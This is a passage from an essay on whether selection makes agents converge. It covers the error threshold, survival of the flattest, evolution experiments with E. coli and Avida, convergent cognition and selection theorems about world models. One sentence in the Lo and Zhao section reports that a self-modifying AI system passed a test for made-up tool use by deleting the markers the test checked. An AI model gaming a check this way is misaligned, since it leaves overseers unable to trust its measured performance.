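Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes produce spin-offs, but Yudkowsky thinks the spin-offs inherit too little. Much of a company's character comes from its leading managers, and a spin-off can't copy them. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate over more than about four generations. DNA, by contrast, has roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation. That is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to spread from a single copy through a population, which Yudkowsky says takes 768 generations, and for a second gene that depends on it to spread afterwards.

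Commenters on the post objected that companies also hand on employees, documents and computer programs, and that a firm can copy a rival's good idea without being its offspring. One of them cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, in which business plans evolve rather than companies. This is a fair answer to the point about chief executives, but accurate copying is still a problem because business plans, unlike software, change a good deal as they pass from one manager to another.

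Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the survivors are more competent on average. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where long-lived stars are easier to find than stars that exploded soon after they formed. Long-lived stars don't pass their longevity on to other stars, so nobody expects to find complicated machinery inside stars for prolonging their lives. One round of elimination picks out the best of what already exists, but cumulative selection also needs the survivors to produce new variants for the next round to act on.

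The difference is easier to see in bits of information. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If seven out of eight firms go bankrupt, bankruptcy has supplied three bits of selection. A complex business method might take 1,000 bits to specify, so nearly all of that information must have come from the people who designed it. Yudkowsky describes such designs as thousand-bit mutations, to which bankruptcy adds only a few bits.

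Yudkowsky's other case is molecular nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom that could copy themselves. They might inherit their instructions perfectly, but then they would vary too little for selection to act on. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, has proposed encrypting the instructions so that a single wrong bit would scramble all of them. A device with a copying error would then fail instead of working slightly differently. The same kind of error correction might let one dominant agent keep all its copies alike.

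Some errors could still get through. A robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom might build a copy of itself with the same fault. Yudkowsky imagines that such a fault lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. This advantage would be perfectly reliable, but selection in the Price equation depends on covariance, which is tiny when the differences are tiny. The machines would also run out of material before they had doubled 270 times, even if they used all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. Over that many doublings, the faulty type would gain on the others by about two parts in a million.

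A commenter replied to Yudkowsky's argument that encryption would be a handicap, because a device has to keep decrypting its own instructions. That handicap only matters if someone also builds devices without encryption, since encrypted devices would be unlikely to lose their encryption by accident. So Yudkowsky's argument works best where one careful designer supplies every device.

### One round of sorting can be enough

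Nick Bostrom replied in the comments that selection can have important results without building anything complex. He imagined nanomachines that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation broke this circuit in one machine, its descendants would keep copying themselves without limit. Breaking an existing circuit takes a single mutation rather than a long series of improvements.

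Bostrom also mentioned Robin Hanson's space colonists, who burn up common resources to travel faster. Such colonists might never become more complex, but if a few of them existed at the start, they would eventually dominate the frontier. In the example with a 3 per cent advantage, the better type likewise goes from 1 per cent to 99 per cent without any new mutations.

Bostrom accepted that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, so the two positions are compatible, but they have different consequences for convergence. Sorting among existing agents can fairly quickly leave a population with a single method, but that method will be the best one an agent already had. Two populations that start with different methods can therefore each become uniform and still differ from each other. Continued variation gives each population a chance to find the other's method.

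### When copying is too inaccurate

Too much variation is also a problem, because a population can lose good variants faster than selection spreads them. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. Take a sequence with L sites and a probability u of a copying error at each. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L. If the best sequence makes s times as many copies as its mutants, it can hold its place only if s(1 − u)^L is greater than 1. For small error rates, this means

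u < (ln s) / L.

With a twofold advantage and 10,000 sites, the limit is 0.693/10,000, or about 0.00007 errors per site. At an error rate of 0.00005, about 61 per cent of copies are perfect, and the best sequence settles at roughly a fifth of the population. At 0.00007, slightly fewer than half are perfect, so making twice as many copies is not quite enough to maintain the best sequence. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the advantage, raising the advantage from twofold to a thousandfold raises the tolerable error rate only about tenfold.

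The limit that copying errors place on sequence length posed a puzzle about the origin of life. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* puts the longest sequence that could survive a 1 per cent error rate at about 100 nucleotides, enough to code for only 33 amino acids. Early molecules probably couldn't copy themselves even that accurately, and more accurate copying seems to require longer molecules.

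A bigger population offers little protection, because the threshold exists even in an infinite one. But *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that whether there is a threshold, and where, depends on the fitness landscape, the relation between each possible sequence and its fitness. Most calculations assume one sequence with high fitness and mutants that all have the same low fitness. In that case, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, a population that crosses the threshold loses its best sequence and then drifts through possible sequences. In many other landscapes some mutations are harmless, which makes a less direct form of selection possible.

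Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, use two strains to show how the advantage of tolerating mutations depends on the mutation rate. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A and one in five is harmless in strain B, while all the others are lethal. If every offspring carries a mutation, twice the fraction of offspring survives in B as in A, so B wins even if A reproduces 1.5 times as fast. If mutations are rare, nearly all offspring survive in both strains and the faster one wins.

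Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". On a fitness landscape, A sits on a high, narrow peak where a small step leads to a steep fall, and B sits on a lower, flatter hill. Wilke and Adami describe experiments on digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for resources. Each of forty strains evolved for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. The experimenters then chose the twelve pairs that differed most in speed and made the two strains in each pair compete. The fast strain was at least 50 per cent faster in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two. It won every contest at low mutation rates but lost every one at high rates.

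In 2003 Wilke and Adami could find no clear case in real viruses of a slower, more robust type outcompeting a faster, more fragile one at high mutation rates, but experiments have since provided some. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, confirmed the effect with two populations of an RNA virus. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a similar experiment on viroids, tiny infectious strands of RNA that live in plants. The fast but fragile species won under normal conditions, and the slower, more robust one won when ultraviolet light caused extra mutations.

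These results complicate the claim that effective agents outlast the rest. The fast programs were better at copying themselves when nothing went wrong, yet their lineages died out. Two populations with the same task can therefore evolve different designs just because one copies less accurately. At high mutation rates, the digital organisms usually became more robust but slower, adding redundancy and losing some highly optimised functions.

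### Where intelligent agents get new variants

Copying errors are the oldest source of variation, but an inefficient one. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and even a helpful one usually disappears by chance while it is still rare. According to Yudkowsky, a new mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, so it would have to arise about 17 times, on average, to spread once.

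Recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, makes new combinations out of variants that already exist. Twenty sites with two variants each allow more than a million combinations, so recombination can keep producing new ones for selection to act on for a long time. It can also bring together two useful mutations that arose in different lineages. But shuffling identical genomes produces nothing new, so recombination stops helping once selection has left only one variant at each site.

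Agents that learn have another source of variation if they can pass on what they learn. Animals rarely do this through their genes, but people teach, and a computer program can make an exact copy of everything it has learned. Deliberate redesign goes further, because a designer can reject a bad idea before anyone builds it and can make many changes at once that would be useless separately.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection, inherited learning and redesign in a single model. Each individual inherits a probability f of choosing action a, and otherwise chooses action b. In each generation everyone faces the same environment, which is in one of two states. Only those who chose a reproduce in the first state, and only those who chose b in the second. If the first state has probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. A lineage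 that always chose the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time that action failed. When f differs from p, the lineage's long-run growth rate falls by the relative entropy of p with respect to f, the same quantity that measured Bob's loss from his false beliefs about the coin.

Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 has the new best behaviour, and all the others have the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed and only the shares of the two lineages change. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, and in each generation it closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one. Under agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage first tries one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. It keeps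 the best variant and then learns as before. The table gives the average number of generations each process takes to recover 99 per cent of the lost growth.

| Process | Generations needed | If nobody starts with the best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | Never adapts |
| Lamarckian | 22 | Still adapts |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | Still adapts |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | Still adapts |

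The model has no mutation, so a Darwinian population that lacks the right behaviour never acquires it. Even when the behaviour exists, it takes a long time to spread if it is rare. When the adapted lineage is already very rare, making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations to the delay. Learning removes this delay because the badly adapted lineage can improve without being replaced by a better one.

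The size of these differences depends partly on the model's assumptions that learning and search always move in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always knows which variant is best. Lo and Zhao also find that learning beats selection in the long run only if it is fast enough. With these numbers, it has to close more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation.

### What selection still explains

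Selection contributes almost nothing in the Lamarckian case. After 22 generations of learning, the gap is 0.9²², or about a tenth, of its original size. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so learning alone reduces it to about 1 per cent of its original value. The lineage that was right from the start would typically grow from 0.01 per cent of the population to only about 0.015 per cent, because its advantage disappears as the others catch up.

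The Price equation gives the same split between learning and selection. In the first generation, learning moves the average behaviour by about 0.02 through the transmission term, while selection moves it by about 0.000003 on average. Nearly everyone has changed their behaviour, but an observer who saw only the population before and after might well think that the fittest had replaced the rest.

This accounting doesn't explain where the ability to learn came from. Human designers have brains that evolved by natural selection, and the firms that employ them have survived competition. Earlier selection may therefore explain why good designers exist, even if it explains little about a particular design. If two separate groups of engineers arrive at the same method, the most likely reason is that both reasoned well about the same problem, which is the route to convergence that Omohundro described.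 Selection then does less to find the method than to remove groups that chose badly.

Designers also bring their own targets, which may differ from what makes a lineage grow. Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent's measured performance keeps improving, but its behaviour settles on the evaluator's target instead of the best one, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. They mention a self-modifying AI system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

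Selection can eventually correct such a mistake, because reproduction depends on what happens and not on the evaluator's opinion. This may take a very long time if the mistake slows growth only slightly. Suppose the evaluator aims for 0.55 when the best behaviour is 0.60. In Lo and Zhao's model, the correct lineage would then need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from 0.01 per cent of the population to half, compared with about 114 if its rivals had kept the old behaviour of 0.40. If no other lineage behaves better, selection can't remove the mistake at all.

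## How repeatable evolution is

Two populations can converge on the best method only if both find it. Biologists have long disagreed about how often separate lineages find the same solutions. The two best-known opponents drew on the same fossils, the roughly 500-million-year-old animals of the Burgess Shale in Canada.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that luck largely decided which of these animals left descendants. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to an early point and letting it play again, and concluded: "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould described two thought experiments, one that restarts evolution from exactly the same conditions and one that changes a small detail at the start. In both, Gould expected the outcome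 to be *contingent*, meaning that it depends on a history that could have gone differently.

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould had celebrated, came to the opposite view, that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". If physics and geometry leave only a few good ways to see, swim or fly, lineages will keep arriving at them. For example, many plants in dry places have independently evolved the same water-saving forms of photosynthesis. In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris adds that archaea and bacteria, two ancient groups of microbes, each evolved a rotating motor to drive the threads they swim with.

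The philosopher Daniel Dennett called solutions of this kind *good tricks*. Eyesight is useful almost everywhere, so many lineages have evolved it. Dennett's related term *forced move* comes from chess, where a player sometimes has only one move that doesn't lose at once. In a post for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compares good tricks with Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals. He notes that natural selection in effect has one goal, reproduction, in many environments, whereas Bostrom's agents could have almost any goal. Convergent evolution is therefore evidence that different lineages reach the same methods when the standard of success is the same, but it doesn't test whether agents with different goals would do so too.

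Lists of examples can't settle the dispute, because each side has a long one. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, but elephants, chameleons and the platypus have no counterparts elsewhere. In New Zealand, where bats were the only native land mammals, evolution produced kiwis, giant eagles and a bat that forages on the ground, rather than replacements that looked like mammals. Biologists also rarely know how many lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the trait, though they can count them in laboratory experiments.

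### Twelve populations from one cell

The biologist Richard Lenski started the Long-Term Evolution Experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from the same cell. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive and compare with its descendants. The populations had no genetic variation at the start, so any similar changes must come from separate new mutations.

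All 12 populations evolved faster growth, higher fitness and larger cells. Lenski had expected smaller cells, because small cells have more surface for absorbing food relative to their volume. The LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution* reports that three genes acquired mutations in every population, but the exact mutations nearly always differed. Most of the bacterium's 4,000 or more genes stayed the same in most or all of the populations.

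In two of the populations, the activity of many genes also changed in the same direction. After 20,000 generations, their patterns of gene activity were more like each other than like the ancestor's. The researchers traced many of these changes to a mutation in *spoT*, a gene that helps to regulate other genes. Eight of the 12 populations had mutations in *spoT*, but one of these two did not, so some other mutation must have had much the same effect in that population.

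The populations differ more than their growth on glucose suggests. After 2,000 generations, performance on maltose varied at least ten times as much between populations as performance on glucose, even though a maltose molecule is just two glucose molecules joined together. Some populations later lost the ability to grow on maltose, and the mutations responsible also made them resistant to a virus they had never encountered.

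Michael Travisano and colleagues used these differences in 1995 to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history. They took one clone from each of the 12 populations at generation 2,000, started three new populations from each, and let all 36 evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. A change in the average of all 36 is a sign of adaptation. Differences between the three populations from one clone must be due to chance, since they began alike. Any further differences between the 12 groups reflect history. The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, but selection quickly made their descendants similar. Cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness, depended more on history and chance.

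### The population that learned to eat citrate

The flasks also contain plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, and its numbers rose several-fold. The other 11 populations had the same ancestor and the same food, but none had evolved this ability after another 20 years, as Minnich and Hovde (2025) confirm in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

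The successful population might have had an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that made the last step possible. To find out, researchers revived 270 clones from different points in its history and let them evolve again. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that 13 of the clones produced 17 new citrate users, and that all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor never produced one. Something in the population's history had therefore made citrate use more likely, although it was still very rare.

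The last step reused a gene that the ancestor already had. The gene makes a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it is normally switched off when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication of 2,933 base pairs of DNA put a copy of the gene next to a promoter (a stretch of DNA that switches genes on) that works in the presence of oxygen. Adding this arrangement to a bacterium with the earlier mutations gave it an advantage of only about 1 per cent, but further copies made citrate use far more effective. The ancestor grew poorly on citrate even with many copies, so the earlier mutations must affect how well the new ability works.

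The value of citrate use also changed over time. According to Blount, Lenski and Losos, the later paper *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) showed that citrate use would have been slightly helpful to the ancestor. Any early citrate user would have lost out to rivals with much more useful mutations for growing on glucose. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful for a time. It became slightly helpful again only after further mutations, and by then competition on glucose had slowed enough for a weak advantage to survive.

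Minnich and Hovde question how strongly this case supports Gould. In earlier work, they and their colleagues evolved new citrate-using bacteria by selecting directly for citrate use, though Blount, Lenski and Losos note that this took prolonged and intense selection. The dispute is partly about what counts as a replay. Citrate use is hard to evolve in a flask where mutations that improve glucose use give a larger advantage, but it may be much easier to evolve when citrate is the main food source.

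### The same genes, but different mutations

Twelve populations are too few to show how many solutions a problem has. In *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence*, Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues (2012) grew 115 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, about the highest temperature the bacteria could survive. By the end, the populations' fitness averaged 1.42 times the ancestor's. The researchers sequenced one genome from each population and excluded one with an unusually high mutation rate. The other 114 averaged 11 mutations each.

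The table compares the average overlap between two populations at different levels of detail. An operon is a group of neighbouring genes that a cell switches on together. A functional unit is a wider group of genes that work together, such as the genes for the parts of one protein complex.

| What the comparison counts | Average overlap between two populations |
|---|---|
| Exact mutations | 2.6% |
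| Genes | 20.2% |
| Operons | 24.5% |
| Functional units | 31.5% |

Broader categories overlap more even by chance, so the increase alone is little evidence of repeatability. But if 11 mutations fell at random among about 4,000 genes, two populations would share only about 0.3 per cent of their mutated genes, and the share observed was some 70 times higher. The figure for functional units is weaker evidence, because the researchers defined those units after seeing which genes had mutated most often.

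One gene, *ybaL*, had mutations in 65 populations. Some changed a single amino acid in the protein, some scrambled the protein's sequence from the mutation onward, and some deleted a large piece of DNA. The benefit probably came from disabling the gene, which many different mutations can do. More surprisingly, many different changes to essential machinery that had to keep working were also useful. Tenaillon and colleagues estimate that at least 850 sites in the frequently mutated genes could have had helpful mutations.

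The populations also followed at least two broad routes. Many had mutations in the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, while others had mutations in *rho*, a protein that stops the copying. Populations with one of these mutations usually lacked the other, and each route made different later mutations more likely. Both routes led to the same average fitness, so measuring fitness alone would not have distinguished them.

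### Programs that evolve

Researchers can trace every step of evolution in computer programs. *Avida* is a software world in which digital organisms, like those Wilke and Adami described, compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave programs extra processing time for performing logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 elsewhere. The ancestral program could copy itself but not perform any logical operations.

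EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations under identical conditions. In those 23, the first program to perform it was 51 to 721 mutational steps from the ancestor and used 17 to 43 instructions for the task. The other 27 populations never evolved EQU in nearly 16,000 generations, although it would have multiplied a program's energy supply by 32.

In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU. None evolved it, even though these populations produced more genetic variants on average. Simpler operations had served as stepping stones, but no particular one was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two simpler operations at a time, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. A good trick may therefore evolve easily when many intermediate steps are useful, but almost never when none are, however large the final reward.

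EQU sometimes evolved through mutations that lowered fitness. In one population, a mutation destroyed a simple operation and cut fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Only two programs had ever carried the harmful mutation on its own, so this solution depended on such rare, unfit programs surviving long enough to mutate again.

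*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviour and code directly. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A large language model proposed changes to the warriors. In each round, the researchers searched for a new warrior that could beat all the earlier champions from the same run. They did 96 separate runs with different starting warriors.

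Kumar and colleagues measured each new warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors. Over successive rounds, the new warriors could beat or draw with more of these opponents, and their scores became more alike across runs. Their source code stayed as varied as before. The researchers call the convergence weak. It is visible only in the average of many runs, and the trend suggests that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

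Some of this convergence may follow from improvement itself. Behaviour is measured as a list of scores, so two warriors that beat every opponent equally quickly would count as identical, even if one scattered harmful instructions through the memory and the other survived by copying itself. The result is better evidence that the warriors became similarly effective than that they settled on one tactic. The measure of code is also indirect, because it compares the programs as text. It still partly reflects what they do, since a simple statistical model using this measure could explain about 44 per cent of the variation in how widely successful they were.

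### Apes, crows and octopuses

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, yet crows and great apes both plan for the future and keep track of complicated social relationships. *Time in mind* lists episodic-like memory, which is memory of what happened, where and when, as another shared ability. Some crows and parrots make tools, and *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* describes their self-control results as often comparable with those of primates. Biologists usually attribute these shared abilities to similar pressures, such as food that varies by place and season.

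A crow's or parrot's brain weighs at most about 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Mammals rely heavily on the cortex, which has a fairly uniform structure of layers and columns. According to *Conscious birds*, researchers have now found layers and columns in birds too, but only in areas that process sensory information. Researchers had long thought that birds had nothing like the cortex.

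Some features of these brains did converge. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four that may be necessary for complex thought in birds:

- many neurons in the areas that combine information
- a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning
- a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine to the areas that combine information
- patterns of neural activity that support working memory

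This is evidence that structure converges, though only at a coarse level. Birds and mammals also inherited neurons, dopamine and the basic plan of the forebrain from their common ancestor, so they began with many of the same parts.

Octopuses and their relatives are a harder test, because their lineage separated from ours more than 550 million years ago. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its brain. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, the structure mammals use to remember events, but they pass tests of episodic-like memory. In these tests, the same cue has led to different results in different settings, so a cuttlefish has to recall the setting in which it learned each one. *The Cosmic Zoo* finds little in common between the brains of clever cephalopods and clever vertebrates except that both are larger than those of less able relatives. *Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews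 and colleagues, 2018) leaves open how far the two kinds of brain have converged.

It is also uncertain whether these animals share a general intelligence or just separate skills. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that researchers have mostly tested crows on the specialities of particular species, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and food hiding in scrub jays. Combining the results could make the crow family seem more versatile than any one species is. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the idea that the cortex, its counterpart in birds and the octopus's vertical lobes are general-purpose computers that evolution has enlarged separately in each lineage. If that criticism is right, similar test results may come from different kinds of mind.

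In the 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*, the philosopher Russell Powell partly defends Gould, because lineages that evolve the same trait often share the developmental machinery that makes it easy to evolve. But Powell treats cognition as an important possible exception, since complex forms of it seem to have evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods.

Three cases are still very few. If ten lineages had a real opportunity to evolve complex cognition, three successes would be impressive, but if 10,000 did, the success rate would be 0.03 per cent. Nobody knows how many did. All the cases also come from one planet and from animals with a common ancestor, and people are better at recognising abilities that resemble their own. Human intelligence adds little evidence, because observers could only ask how likely such intelligence was on a planet where it had evolved.

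### Why function converges more than implementation

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species and found that, in many of them, populations in the same conditions usually reached similar fitness but differed more in their other traits and still more in their genes. Orgogozo (2015) likewise argues in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* that evolution can be predictable at higher levels even though individual mutations are not.

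The Price equation explains part of this, because selection acts only on traits that correlate with fitness. If two mutations disable *ybaL* equally well and have no other effects, selection will favour both equally over the working gene, so chance determines which one a population ends up with. If 850 mutations were equally likely to come first, two populations would have a 1 in 850 chance of starting with the same one.

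Chance affects which mutation spreads even when one is better, because a helpful mutation's probability of spreading is only about twice its advantage. Suppose a population can acquire either feature A, with an advantage of 10 per cent, or feature B, with an advantage of 8 per cent. If the two arise equally often, A has about a 20 per cent probability of spreading each time it appears, and B has about 16 per cent. B would spread first in about 44 per cent of populations.

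Those populations may never switch to A. Suppose A and B interfere with each other, so that an individual with both has a fitness of 0.95, while one with neither has 1.00. A population with B has a fitness of 1.08. A alone would give it 1.10, but to get there it would first have to lose B or add A to B. Either step lowers fitness, so selection works against it. Biologists call such a position a *local optimum*, a peak on the fitness landscape with a higher one elsewhere. Populations do sometimes cross the valley between peaks, as the program in Avida did, but usually only by luck.

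A lineage's ancestry determines which solutions it can easily evolve. Woodpeckers hammer into dead wood with their beaks and reach the grubs inside with a long tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws through the wood and pulls grubs out with a long, thin finger. Each lineage modified body parts it had inherited. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) finds that even within one species, adaptation to heat depends on the genes a population starts with.

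Close relatives often evolve in the same way because they start near the same fitness peaks. Convergence between them is therefore weaker evidence for a universal solution than convergence between a crow and an octopus. Unrelated agents are also more likely to differ in structure, even when the same pressures have made them act alike. These hidden differences can matter later, as they did when the bacteria that had all become good at using glucose were given maltose.

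Structure can vary more when more designs can perform the same task. There are many ways to disable a gene and at least two ways to get a grub out of a log, but if a task had only one workable design, structure would have to converge along with behaviour. Some theorems suggest that tasks requiring flexible planning come close to this case, because any agent that succeeds at enough of them must contain a model of its world.

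## What theorems say about the cognitive structure of successful agents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term *selection theorem* for a result that connects a broad class of environments with the kinds of agent that natural selection, machine learning or market competition would favour there. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to collect and improve these results.

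These theorems describe an agent's *type signature*. Programmers use the term for the kinds of data that a function takes and returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" do different things, but they have the same type signature because each takes a number and returns a number. An agent's type signature covers its main parts and the mathematical objects that can represent them, what passes between those parts and the outside world, and how this abstract description relates to the agent's neurons or transistors.

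*Understanding Selection Theorems* illustrates the idea with robots that mop and polish floors. One prototype prefers a polished floor until the floor is polished, then prefers an unpolished one, so it applies and removes polish forever. It also treats its camera image as the room itself, so a photograph of a different room can fool it. A better prototype ranks the possible states of the room consistently and remembers where it is. If the builder keeps scrapping the worse robots, the remaining robots will have goals and world models of the better type. But an image alone is a good enough world model for a program that plays Pac-Man, because the screen shows everything the program needs.

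A typical selection theorem proves that if a strategy lacks a certain type signature, some other strategy beats it. Selection itself doesn't appear in most of these theorems. To predict what selection will produce, we have to assume that the process can find the better strategy and that it rewards success as defined in the theorem.

### Agents that bet

The best-known examples are the *coherence theorems*. They show, under various assumptions, that if no alternative strategy beats an agent's own, the agent must act as if it had a utility function and a probability distribution and maximised expected utility. Suppose an agent will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It spends £1.20 on the two tickets and gets back £1 whatever the weather. An agent whose probabilities add up to 1 would refuse at least one of the tickets, so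 it should end up richer where such offers are common.

*Some existing selection theorems*, also by Wentworth, lists what these theorems usually assume. The agent's choices are bets on outcomes specified in advance, some resource works like money, and the agent has no internal state that affects its choices. The theorems' conclusion is also only about behaviour, and an agent can act as if it had a utility function without storing one anywhere.

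The assumption about internal states matters more than it may seem to. Suppose two partners own a shop, one wanting higher profits and the other shorter hours, and each can veto any change. If they now work long hours for high profits, they will refuse to switch to short hours and low profits. If they start with short hours, they will refuse to switch to long hours, even if that option becomes slightly more profitable. No single utility function over profits and hours fits these choices. Refusing to switch in either direction would mean the two options were equally good, but then a small increase in the profits from long hours would make the partners choose them. Yet the partners never accept a change that both of them dislike, so nobody can drain their money as the ticket seller could. Wentworth conjectures that when internal states matter, the unbeaten strategies are those of committees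 like this one, and has proved it for cases without probabilities. Financial markets seem to be committees of this kind.

The *Kelly criterion*, the rule of maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, deals with selection more directly. If bets are independent and agents can stake any part of their wealth each time, those that follow the rule have the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time has a long-run growth rate of

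g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.2. The table shows how the agent's wealth multiplies over 100 bets, first on average and then in the typical case of 60 heads and 40 tails.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 times | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 51 times | 7.5 times |
| 40% | 2,200 times | 0.78 times |
| 100% | 83 million times | Nothing |

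Staking everything on every bet gives by far the best average, but only because of a tiny chance of winning 100 times in a row. Nearly everyone who tries it soon goes bankrupt. Wentworth points out that the Kelly criterion only predicts which bettors will still have money, and gives no reason to want the logarithm of wealth.

This puts some terminal goals at a disadvantage. An agent that wanted the highest average number of paperclips after the last bet, and could buy them at a fixed price, would stake all its money on every bet. But the result depends on the betting arrangement. In the complete markets that Blume and Easley studied, investors' attitudes to risk did not affect who survived.

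### Agents that regulate

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which they summarized as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A good thermostat, for example, would have to contain a model of the room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the proof establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which never chooses at random. Conant and Ashby count that policy as the model, but it could be to do the same thing in every situation, as a heater that is always on does.

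Wentworth's repair, the Gooder Regulator Theorem, adds memory and a variety of tasks. The agent sees some data, stores a summary, and only then learns which task it faces. Selection favours good results and small summaries. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the best summary is equivalent to a list of how probable each state of the system is, given the data. For example, someone who only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella can look at the sky and remember just the decision, but someone who may have to decide about a picnic, a harvest or a bet at any odds has to remember how likely it is to rain.

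### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent's competence alone implies that it has a model of the world, without assuming anything about its memory. Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error.

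The agent's goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent satisfies a *regret bound*:

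probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest possible probability of success.

If δ is 0.1, for instance, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem then shows that anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible tasks. Suppose a robot must try a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 30 per cent of attempts. The robot first presses one of two buttons. With red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and with blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 2, blue gives a 62 per cent chance of success, so a good robot presses blue. When r is 3, red gives 65 per cent, so it presses red. Someone who had never seen the door could tell from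 this switch that it opens on between about 26 and 36 per cent of attempts. With 100 attempts, the range would narrow to 29.6 to 30.6 per cent. The same procedure works for every other action and outcome, and the full proof needs only a small set of such goals.

A goal of ten attempts has a depth of 21, with one step for the button and two for each attempt, reaching the door and getting a particular result. With δ at 0.1, the theorem limits the error for this door to 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the limit falls below 0.05 only at depths of about 1,700 or more. So even an unreliable agent must know a lot about its world if it has some success with very long plans. It may still know nothing about rare events, because for an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the bound at depth 201 is more than three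 times that probability.

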